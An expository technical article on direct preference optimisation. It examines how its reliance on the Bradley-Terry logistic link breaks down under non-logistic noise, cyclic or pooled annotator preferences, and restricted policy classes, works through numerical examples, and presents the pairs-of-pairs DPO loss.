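# Pairwise preference data in direct preference optimisation without the Bradley-Terry link

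## Preference pairs, the link function and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a developer first trains a separate reward model on the judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce text with high reward. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss on a stored set of comparisons. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 acted as judge and preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm.

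Inferring rewards from preference judgements requires a link function, which converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that people prefer one to the other. DPO uses the logistic function.

### A reward plus noise

Each record of preference data contains a prompt $x$, two responses to it and a label that marks which response the annotator preferred ($y_w$) and which they didn't ($y_l$). Both responses usually come from the same model, after some supervised fine-tuning on good examples. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used for their dialogue experiments, contains 170,000 conversations that each end in such a pair. The label doesn't record how strong the preference was, so "slightly better" and "far better" get the same label.

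It may seem odd that single bits could reveal a quantity like reward. What makes it possible is that people disagree, and disagree more often about close cases. A random utility model, a standard tool in economics, makes this precise. Each response has a reward $r^*(x,y)$ common to all annotators. On each occasion the annotator adds a random shock $\epsilon$ to each of the two rewards and picks the larger total. The first response wins when $\epsilon_2 - \epsilon_1$ is smaller than its lead in reward, so

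$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the shocks. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, spells out the condition for this: the shocks must be independent of the prompt and of the responses. Under that condition the noise distribution fixes the link, and one link serves for every comparison in the dataset.

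If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve common in choice models), $F$ is the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which gives the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If the shocks are normal, $F$ is the normal distribution function and the link is called probit. When the two curves are scaled to the same slope at zero, they are nearly equal for small reward differences. At a difference of 1, the better response wins about 73% of comparisons under either link. At a difference of 4, the worse response still wins 1.8% of comparisons under the logistic link and 0.6% under the probit.

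DPO relies heavily on the Bradley-Terry property that the preference log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the reward difference. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If annotators prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1. The random-utility framework does not guarantee that real annotators' noise has a distribution that produces this property.

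### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Leave the preference data aside for a moment and suppose the reward $r(x,y)$ is available. A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is a policy $\pi$. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

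averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the frozen model from which training starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that $\pi$ itself generates, and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying that price. The reward model is accurate only near the text it has seen, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

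If $\pi$ may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Combining the reward and the penalty under one expectation turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is maximised at $\pi = \pi^*$. This optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

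As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The trick in DPO is to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

So a policy's own probabilities reveal a reward for which that policy is optimal. Call $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ the implied reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$. (Rafailov and colleagues multiply it by $\beta$; leaving $\beta$ outside makes the role of scale easier to follow.) The troublesome $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so it cancels:

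$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\,\big[h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)\big].$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewriting rewards as policies in this way loses no generality if the reference gives every response some probability and the policy can be any distribution. Every reward function then equals exactly one function of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A real network can represent only some of these policies, and therefore only some of the rewards.

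Up to this point the argument has used a scalar reward and a KL penalty, and nothing about how annotators choose. The logistic assumption enters at the next step and nowhere else. Put the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the probability of the observed label becomes $\sigma(\beta s_\theta)$, where the margin

$$s_\theta = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

is the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss,

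$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log\sigma(\beta s_\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\log(1+e^{-\beta s_\theta})\big].$$

If the noise is assumed to be normal, the normal distribution function replaces $\sigma$ and every earlier step stays the same. The rest of the derivation doesn't depend on the choice of link, so the link can also be learned from the data.

The DPO loss contains no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, present only through the reference model in the ratio. The policy's final divergence from the reference model is therefore a result of training, and the developer has to measure it afterwards.

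### One pair by hand

In one example pair, the reference policy assigns log-probability $-42$ to the preferred response and $-38$ to the other. After some training, the policy assigns $-40$ and $-39$. The implied rewards are $+2$ and $-1$, and the margin is 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the predicted probability of the label is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$ and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. Before training, the policy equalled the reference, so every margin was 0 and every loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$.

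The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta s_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a weight $\sigma(-\beta s_\theta)$ that depends on how well the policy already orders the pair. Here the weight is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.426$. It was 0.5 at the start, would be 0.574 at a margin of $-3$, and falls below 0.05 only when the margin reaches about 30. The weight seems important. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises one log-probability and lowers the other without this weight, and on summarisation the model produced long strings of the word "when".

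The example also shows that a positive margin does not guarantee that the policy finds the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. The preferred response still has the lower log-probability ($-40$ against $-39$), and training has only narrowed the gap. Nor does a positive margin guarantee that the preferred response has become more probable. If the policy had instead assigned $-43$ to the preferred response and $-42$ to the rejected one, both would have lost probability, but the margin would still be 3 and the loss 0.554. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) make both points in general in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The sign of the margin depends on which response has the larger ratio of policy to reference probability, and the preferred response can have the larger ratio even when both responses have become less likely.

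### DPO as a classifier of pairs

Wills and colleagues treat DPO as binary logistic prediction, which is an exact description. The input is a prompt with two responses in some order, the label records whether the annotator preferred the first, and the classifier's score is $f = \beta[h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)]$. The model predicts that the annotator preferred the first response when $f > 0$. Unlike an ordinary classifier's score, $f$ must be a difference of two numbers, one for each response, and each number must be the log-ratio of a policy that the network can represent.

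Suppose those restrictions are absent and a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response of a pair. The expected loss at score $f$ is $-p\log\sigma(f) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-f)$, and its derivative is $\sigma(f) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest when $\sigma(f) = p$, which makes $f$ equal to the preference log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If three in four annotators prefer the first response, the best score is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

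That calculation uses no link function, so an unrestricted classifier with logistic loss recovers the log-odds whatever process produced $p$. DPO assumes Bradley-Terry when it treats the log-odds as a difference of rewards and then builds the policy from those rewards. The loss alone does not require that assumption.

### Scale, prompt constants and the KL budget

An error in the learned reward is harmless if it adds the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, even if the constant differs between prompts. It changes neither the preference probabilities, which depend on reward differences, nor the optimal policy, because the constant cancels between the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove both results.

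For fixed $\beta$, the scale of the reward affects the optimal policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the better one probability 0.731, with a KL divergence of 0.111 from the reference. Doubling the rewards to 2 and 0 with the same $\beta$ raises the probability to 0.881 and the divergence to 0.328.

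Kallus instead maximises the average reward subject to a limit $\kappa$, the KL budget, on the average divergence from the reference. The solution has the same exponential form, but the budget determines $\beta$. With $\kappa = 0.111$ in the example, doubling the rewards raises $\beta$ from 1 to 2, and the policy returns to 0.731. Multiplying all rewards by any positive number leaves the policy unchanged as long as the budget binds, meaning that simply maximising reward would exceed it.

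The multiplier must be the same for all prompts. The divergence budget is an average over prompts, so doubling the rewards at only one prompt would use more of the budget there and leave less for the others. The invariance also does not hold for every transformation that preserves order, because the policy at a fixed budget depends on the ratios of reward gaps. For example, it depends on whether the gap between the best and second-best responses is two or ten times the gap between the second and third.

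The target does not depend on the scale of the rewards, which is convenient because preference data alone cannot identify that scale. Multiplying both the rewards and the noise by ten leaves every preference probability unchanged. Bradley-Terry fixes the scale by convention, using the spread of the logistic noise as the unit of reward.

### The training beta and a temperature chosen later

In the DPO loss, multiplying the margin $s$ by $\beta$ gives the log-odds. For the pair on which annotators split three to one, the loss is lowest at $\beta s = 1.10$, so training drives the margin towards 11 at $\beta = 0.1$ and towards 1.1 at $\beta = 1$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore gives a policy further from the reference. To explore the trade-off between reward and divergence in their sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues trained separate policies with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5.

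A developer can also adjust the distance after training. Given a trained policy $\pi_\theta$, choose a temperature $b > 0$ and sample from

$$\pi_b(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/b}.$$

This divides every margin by $b$ without changing the order of the implied rewards. Setting $b = 1$ gives the trained policy, while a larger $b$ moves the policy closer to the reference and a smaller $b$ moves it further away. In the ideal case, changing $b$ after training has the same effect as changing $\beta$ during training. For example, a policy trained at $\beta = 1$ and then used at $b = 0.1$ has a margin of 11 on the three-to-one pair, just as if it had been trained at $\beta = 0.1$. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) derives this equivalence for exact optima and uses it to avoid repeated training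 runs. With a finite network and a short run, the equivalence is only approximate, because $\beta$ also affects the size of the gradients and how soon they shrink.

Kallus relies on this separation when comparing methods. He trains DPO at $\beta = 1$, then scans a grid of temperatures and compares rewards at the same KL budget, so that no method scores higher merely by drifting further from the reference. Choosing $b$ this way requires searching over one number, using prompts and an estimate of the divergence but no new preference labels.

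Sampling from $\pi_b$ is awkward for a model that generates one token at a time, so the usual shortcut is to mix the two models' next-token scores (logits), with weight $1/b$ on the trained policy and $1 - 1/b$ on the reference. Kallus points out that this only approximates $\pi_b$, because it omits a factor for the total weight of all continuations after each candidate token. The approximation is good when the trained policy stays near the reference. It also requires running both models at once, which, according to *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025), doubles decoding time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this overhead by training a single model to match the mixed distribution.

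## What a wrong link does to DPO

Minimising the logistic loss with an unrestricted model would recover the preference log-odds of every pair, but DPO can express them only as differences between scores. When annotators' noise is not logistic, the log-odds generally do not have that form, so DPO can only approximate them.

### Log-odds around a triangle

Write $f^*(x,y,y')$ for the log-odds that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$, which are finite as long as annotators are not unanimous. Score differences cancel around any three responses:

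$$[h(y_1)-h(y_2)]+[h(y_2)-h(y_3)]+[h(y_3)-h(y_1)]=0.$$

Suppose a true reward exists and the link is $F$, so that a reward difference of $u$ gives log-odds of $g(u)=\log\frac{F(u)}{1-F(u)}$. The log-odds cancel around every triangle of responses only if $g(u+v)=g(u)+g(v)$. If rewards can take any value, the only continuous solutions are straight lines through the origin, which make $F$ the logistic link up to scale. Any other link, including probit, breaks the condition even when all annotators share one reward and majority preferences are transitive.

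Wills and colleagues measure the violation with a quantity they call triangle-curl,

$$\mathcal{I}(f^*)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_{12}+\ell_{23}+\ell_{31})^2\big],$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds that annotators prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and the three responses are independent draws for the same prompt. They prove that it is zero exactly when preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. One direction is the cancellation above. For the other, define the score $s^*(x,y)$ as the average of $f^*(x,y,U)$ over a random third response $U$. If every triangle sums to zero, then $f^*(x,y,y')=s^*(x,y)-s^*(x,y')$.

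They then relate curl to the loss. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of scores that a model can represent, write $\Delta_s$ for the differences of a score $s$, and let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest expected loss of any classifier of pairs. The best score in $\mathcal{S}$ satisfies

$$\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(\Delta_s)-\mathcal{L}^*\;\le\;\frac18\inf_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac1{24}\,\mathcal{I}(f^*).$$

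The second derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4, so the excess loss is at most one eighth of the mean squared error in the log-odds. The differences $\Delta_{s^*}$ are the least-squares approximation to the log-odds, with mean squared error $\mathcal{I}(f^*)/3$. Together these facts give the constants in the bound. The first term on the right depends on the model, and for a standard family of neural networks and a sufficiently smooth $s^*$, it shrinks to zero as depth and width grow. The second term depends only on the annotators and on which responses they see.

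An upper bound alone leaves open the possibility that curl causes DPO no excess loss, so Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound of $\frac{\delta^2}{6}\mathcal{I}(f^*)$. It holds if, for some $\delta>0$, all true preference probabilities and all probabilities that any model in the class can predict lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Ordinary networks violate this condition because their scores can grow without limit. Wills and colleagues therefore clip the scores to an interval $[-B,B]$ and assume true probabilities between $a$ and $1-a$. The lower bound then holds for any $\delta$ below both $a$ and $\sigma(-2B)$, and adding model capacity does not remove it. Both bounds also assume that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from one distribution, and that the log-odds have a finite mean square.

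### Three responses under a non-logistic link

The example in this subsection is this reference's own, as is its arithmetic. Responses A, B and C to one prompt have rewards 3, 1 and 0, all three pairs are equally common in the data, and the link is

$$F(u)=0.5\,\sigma(4(u-1.5))+0.5\,\sigma(4(u+1.5)).$$

This link could arise from position bias. Suppose annotators see the two responses in random order, add 1.5 to the reward of whichever comes first, and otherwise have logistic noise with a quarter of the usual spread. Averaging over the two orders gives $F$. The curve is nearly flat around zero and steep around $\pm1.5$, so a reward gap of 1 barely affects the labels, while a gap of 2 has a clear effect.

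With unlimited data and no restriction on the three scores, minimising the DPO loss gives:

| Comparison | Reward gap | True preference | True log-odds | DPO's prediction | DPO's fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 94.0% | 2.76 | 96.5% | 3.31 |
| B over C | 1 | 56.0% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.34 |
| A over C | 3 | 99.9% | 6.69 | 97.5% | 3.64 |

The fitted gaps are differences in $\beta h$, the quantity DPO treats as reward. The true log-odds of the two short steps add up to 3.00, but the long step has log-odds of 6.69, so the triangle sum is $-3.70$. DPO spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs, so at the minimum of the loss its predictions are 2.4 percentage points too high on each short step and 2.4 points too low on the long one.

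DPO orders all three pairs correctly, but it makes A's lead over B nearly ten times B's lead over C, when the true ratio is two. Even under a fixed KL budget, this error changes how the policy divides probability among the three responses.

This is hard to detect from the loss, because DPO's expected loss exceeds the best possible by only 0.0097 per comparison. A larger network could not reduce that excess, because the calculation already allows any scores. The general bounds are also too loose to show much about the size of the error. Under the independent sampling that Wills and colleagues assume, a third of the draws would pair a response with itself, which reduces the excess to 0.0065. The curl is 3.04, so their upper bound is 0.127. Their lower bound is below one millionth, since $\delta$ must be smaller than the 0.12% of annotators who prefer C to A. The theorem proves that some excess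 loss is unavoidable, but in this case the actual minimum is thousands of times higher than the one it guarantees.

The fitted ratio also depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If a Bradley-Terry model is correct and the compared pairs connect the responses, the weights do not affect the answer. Otherwise they can affect it a great deal. Suppose the dataset in the example omits one of the three pairs:

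- Without A against C, DPO fits gaps of 2.76 and 0.24, a ratio of about 11.5 to 1.
- Without B against C, the gaps are 2.76 and 3.94, and B's lead over C is now the larger.
- Without A against B, they are 6.45 and 0.24, or 27 to 1.

In all three cases, DPO exactly reproduces the preference probabilities of the compared pairs, so checking the fit on held-out labels for those pairs would not reveal a problem.

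A longer chain of comparisons can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared. For example, suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 2.5, and annotators compare only neighbours in that list. In log-odds, W leads X and X leads Y by 0.24 each, while Z leads Y by 1.10. DPO therefore places Z above W by 0.62, although W has the higher reward. Every label-based check on the three compared pairs would again find no errors.

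### Cyclic preferences

Preferences can still come from an underlying reward when the link is wrong, but no reward can produce cyclic preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_1$, each by two to one. The three log-odds sum to $3\log2\approx2.08$, whereas Bradley-Terry requires them to sum to zero. By symmetry, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. DPO would then leave the reference policy unchanged, with a loss of 0.693, while an unrestricted pairwise classifier would reach 0.637.

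Choosing a better link cannot help here. Any increasing link favours the response with the higher reward, and three rewards cannot each be larger than the next in a cycle. Curl is positive both here and in the A, B, C example, where the link is wrong, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. They differ in whether the majority preferences are transitive, which they are in the A, B, C example but not here.

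Dong and colleagues prove their own lower bound on the error caused by non-zero triangle sums. It weights each triangle by how evenly annotators split on its most lopsided pair, instead of using a single worst-case $\delta$ for the whole dataset. The bound requires that the model's prediction for each pair is no more extreme than the true probability. They call this condition mild, but it may be less mild than it sounds, because DPO's fit to the A, B, C example breaks it by predicting 96.5% for A over B when the true probability is 94.0%.

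### Annotators with different rewards

Bradley-Terry can also fail for a population even if it holds for every individual in it. Preference datasets usually pool many annotators, and an average of logistic curves centred on different reward gaps need not be logistic. Pooling can also produce cycles. Suppose three equally large groups have sharp preferences in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. This is the two-to-one cycle above, although no individual has cyclic preferences.

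Pooling annotators can cause a further problem that curl does not detect. Suppose 70% of annotators value A above B by 1, and the other 30% value B above A by 5. If each person chooses by Bradley-Terry, A wins $0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-5)=51.4\%$ of comparisons, even though B is better by 0.8 on average. With only two responses there is no triangle, so a Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled data perfectly and DPO learns that A is better. This happens because the logistic curve saturates, so a strong preference affects the win rate little more than a moderate one.

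Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the trained policy, in the worst case over populations. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by Bradley-Terry with reward differences multiplied by a sharpness $k$. If each person supplies only one comparison, every alignment method has a distortion of at least

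$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

for some population, even without a KL constraint. At $k=5$ this is 2.53, so the guaranteed share of the optimum is no more than 40%. Part of the loss is therefore the fault of the data and not of DPO.

But DPO does worse than the data require. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about $k$, twice the unavoidable amount when $k$ is large. With a KL constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially in $k$, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a pair are correlated draws. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that wins at least half its comparisons on average against any other policy within the same KL budget, keeps distortion at about $k/2$ in all these settings. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues assume a policy class expressive enough to represent any distribution, so we can infer little from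 them about a typical population.

According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the policy DPO learns from a mixed population agrees with the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average win rate against the others. The same paper argues that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward. In the 70/30 example, a population of identical people with a reward gap of 0.055 would produce the same 51.4%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice between two options can hide people who have no preference.

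A better link would not supply information missing from binary labels, so more informative feedback may be the only remedy. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis studied DPO when annotators differ in unobserved ways. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that binary labels can mix the preferences of subpopulations so that no analysis can separate them without additional structure. They therefore propose ternary feedback, which involves three responses at a time.

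### A policy class too small for the reward

The remaining failure can occur even when everyone shares a single reward and the link is logistic. The curl is then zero, but the network may be unable to represent the policy that corresponds to that reward.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. The trainable policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$, so raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. Nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between the first response and the third.

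Annotators favour the first response over the third by a reward gap of 1, so DPO sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1. At $\beta=1$ the policy becomes roughly 67%, 9% and 24%. The best response loses most of its probability, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This would happen even with infinitely many labels and no noise beyond what Bradley-Terry allows. As with a wrong link, the result depends on the mix of comparisons. If the three pairs were equally common, $\theta$ would be about $-0.43$ and the average reward would be 2.17.

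More capacity does help here, because a policy with a second free parameter could fit all three rewards. Gopalan and colleagues instead propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the implied rewards during training to account for the part of the rewards that the policy cannot represent. Two-stage RLHF with the same small policy class avoids the problem in their example, because its reward model can represent the true reward and its second stage maximises average reward directly.

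### Evidence from real preferences

Measuring curl on real data requires several responses to the same prompt and enough labels per pair to estimate probabilities. The usual DPO dataset has neither. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data have one labelled pair per conversation, so they contain no triangles to test. Wills and colleagues report no experiments and leave an estimator of curl to future work.

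A good Bradley-Terry fit would not establish that human noise is logistic, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry holds automatically if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$. A developer can bring this about by taking all the preferred responses from a strong model and all the rejected ones from a weak model. The data would then fit well whatever the form of human noise, because the fit would reflect only the difference between the two models.

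Dong and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. They split the excess loss into embedding loss, which arises when a model's internal representation does not distinguish between responses, and agreement cost, which arises when no scalar reward reproduces the preferences among the responses that the representation does distinguish. They computed both on joke ratings (the Jester dataset), sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). As the representation became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They found the same pattern for explicit reward models and for the rewards implied by DPO.

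The embedding loss is a version of the small-class failure, and the agreement cost shows that real pooled preferences depart from Bradley-Terry. It is harder to say which departure causes that cost. Dong and colleagues explain it by cycles, but a wrong link also produces it without any cycle, as in the A, B, C example. In the joke and sushi data, each person's comparisons come from their own ratings or ranking and are therefore transitive, so any inconsistency must come from combining people. That inconsistency could be described as different rewards or as a shared reward with non-logistic noise, and the loss does not distinguish the two. Jokes and sushi also differ from the long text responses on which developers train language models.

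Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, take another approach and test whether a model without the scalar restriction predicts preferences better. Their general preference model (GPM) keeps the logistic curve but gives each response a vector $v$ with an even number of coordinates. In two dimensions, the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

$$v_{i,1}v_{j,2}-v_{i,2}v_{j,1}.$$

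If the second coordinate is the same constant for every response, the form is a scaled difference of first coordinates, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart give a cycle of preferences instead. With enough dimensions, the form can represent any set of log-odds in which swapping two responses flips the sign, so it covers both wrong links and cycles. The model still processes each response only once.

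Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry and GPM models on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. With Gemma-2B-it as the base, average accuracy was 74.85% for Bradley-Terry and 82.29% for GPM. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 90.56% and 91.90%. Both GPM figures are for the number of dimensions that scored best on RewardBench; with two dimensions, GPM scored 80.33% and 91.37%.

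These gains are weak evidence of cycles or of a wrong link. RewardBench tests only whether a model can pick the better of two responses, and a scalar reward could in principle do so every time. The margin shrank from 7.4 points to 1.3 with the larger base model, as expected if GPM's extra dimensions partly made up for limited capacity. GPM also differs from the Bradley-Terry model in other ways, such as its fixed-length vectors and a scale that depends on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model still beat every version of GPM on safety with the smaller base model and on reasoning with the larger one.

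In a second test, Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated on several criteria, by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences and Bradley-Terry between 50% and 63%. A scalar reward can satisfy at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so Bradley-Terry could not have exceeded 67%. The result confirms that GPM can represent cycles, but it does not show how often annotators produce them when applying their usual judgement, because Zhang and colleagues constructed these cycles themselves.

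They also used both models to train policies and compared the outputs with those of GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model acts as judge. Policies trained with GPM had higher raw win rates. In one series with the 2-billion-parameter preference models, the win rate after three rounds was 48.25%, against 44.20% with Bradley-Terry. But the GPM responses were about 20% longer, and after the benchmark's correction for length, GPM was behind, at 37.74% against 42.21%. The more flexible preference model may have learned from the labels to favour longer responses.

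## Pairs-of-pairs DPO: comparing one preference pair with another

Ranking preference probabilities does not require the link function needed to fit them. If all annotators share one reward and the link is increasing, a response with a larger reward lead over its alternative is more likely to be preferred, whatever the link's shape. Kallus builds a training objective on this fact and derives from it a loss he calls pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO). The loss applies DPO's logistic curve to two comparisons at a time.

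### From a ranking question to a loss

For a comparison between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, numbered in the order the dataset lists them, let $t = h(x,y_1)-h(x,y_2)$ be the first response's implied reward minus the second's. The label is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. If the policy's implied rewards are reasonably accurate, comparisons labelled 1 should tend to have larger values of $t$ than those labelled 0.

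The AUC (area under the curve, a standard measure of ranking quality) is the probability that a random comparison labelled 1 has a larger $t$ than a random comparison labelled 0, with ties counting one half. It depends only on the order of the $t$ values, so any strictly increasing transformation of $t$ leaves it unchanged, and its definition includes no link function. The two comparisons usually come from different prompts, which is allowed because each prompt's constant has already cancelled within $t$.

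Now turn every comparison round, where necessary, so that the winner comes first. The winner's lead is the margin $s$, and the original $t$ equals $s$ if the label was 1 and $-s$ if it was 0. For a comparison $i$ labelled 1 and a comparison $j$ labelled 0, the question "is $t_i$ larger than $t_j$?" becomes

$$s_i > -s_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_i+s_j>0.$$

The left side is the winner's lead in comparison $i$, and $-s_j$ is the loser's lead in comparison $j$. If $s_i=2$ and $s_j=-1$, the policy ranks the responses of comparison $j$ in the wrong order, but the couple still satisfies the inequality because the winner's lead of 2 in $i$ is larger than the loser's lead of 1 in $j$.

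Ordinary accuracy on preference pairs depends only on whether $s_i>0$. Kallus points out that the ranking test instead compares each comparison with many thresholds, one for every other comparison, so it is sensitive to the sizes of the leads as well as their signs. However, the test requires the same link for the whole dataset. If annotators' noise varied from prompt to prompt and we knew only that its median was zero, a lead of 2 on one prompt could be weaker evidence than a lead of 1 on another. According to Kallus, we could then do little more than test against zero.

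With $n$ oriented comparisons, the empirical AUC is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(s_i+s_j),$$

where $\phi$ is 1 for a positive number, 0 for a negative one and ½ at zero. This function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives a neural network nothing to follow. Kallus replaces the step with a surrogate, a smooth loss that falls as $s_i+s_j$ grows. He lists the exponential and squared hinge losses as possible choices, but the one he uses is the logistic loss, which gives

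$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PoP}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big).$$

DPO at $\beta=1$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-s_i}\big).$$

The two losses use the same margins and the same curve. Kallus proves the ranking guarantees for the step function, and only weaker versions of them hold for the logistic surrogate.

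### The symmetric link, and doing without it

Turning comparisons round needs a justification. It treats a comparison with lead $t$ and label 0 as if it were one with lead $-t$ and label 1. This is harmless if the link is symmetric,

$$F(u)=1-F(-u),$$

so that swapping two responses swaps their chances of winning. The logistic and probit links are both symmetric.

The obvious way for symmetry to fail is position bias in a dataset that lists the responses in the order in which annotators saw them. Two equally good responses then get label 1 more than half the time, so $F(0)>\tfrac12$. For such data Kallus gives a version that uses only couples with opposite labels:

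$$\frac{1}{n_0 n_1}\sum_{i:\,z_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,z_j=0}\log\big(1+e^{-(t_i-t_j)}\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the label of comparison $i$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of comparisons with each label. Since $t_i=s_i$ and $t_j=-s_j$ in these couples, every term has the same form as before, $\log(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)})$. The only change is that couples with equal labels drop out.

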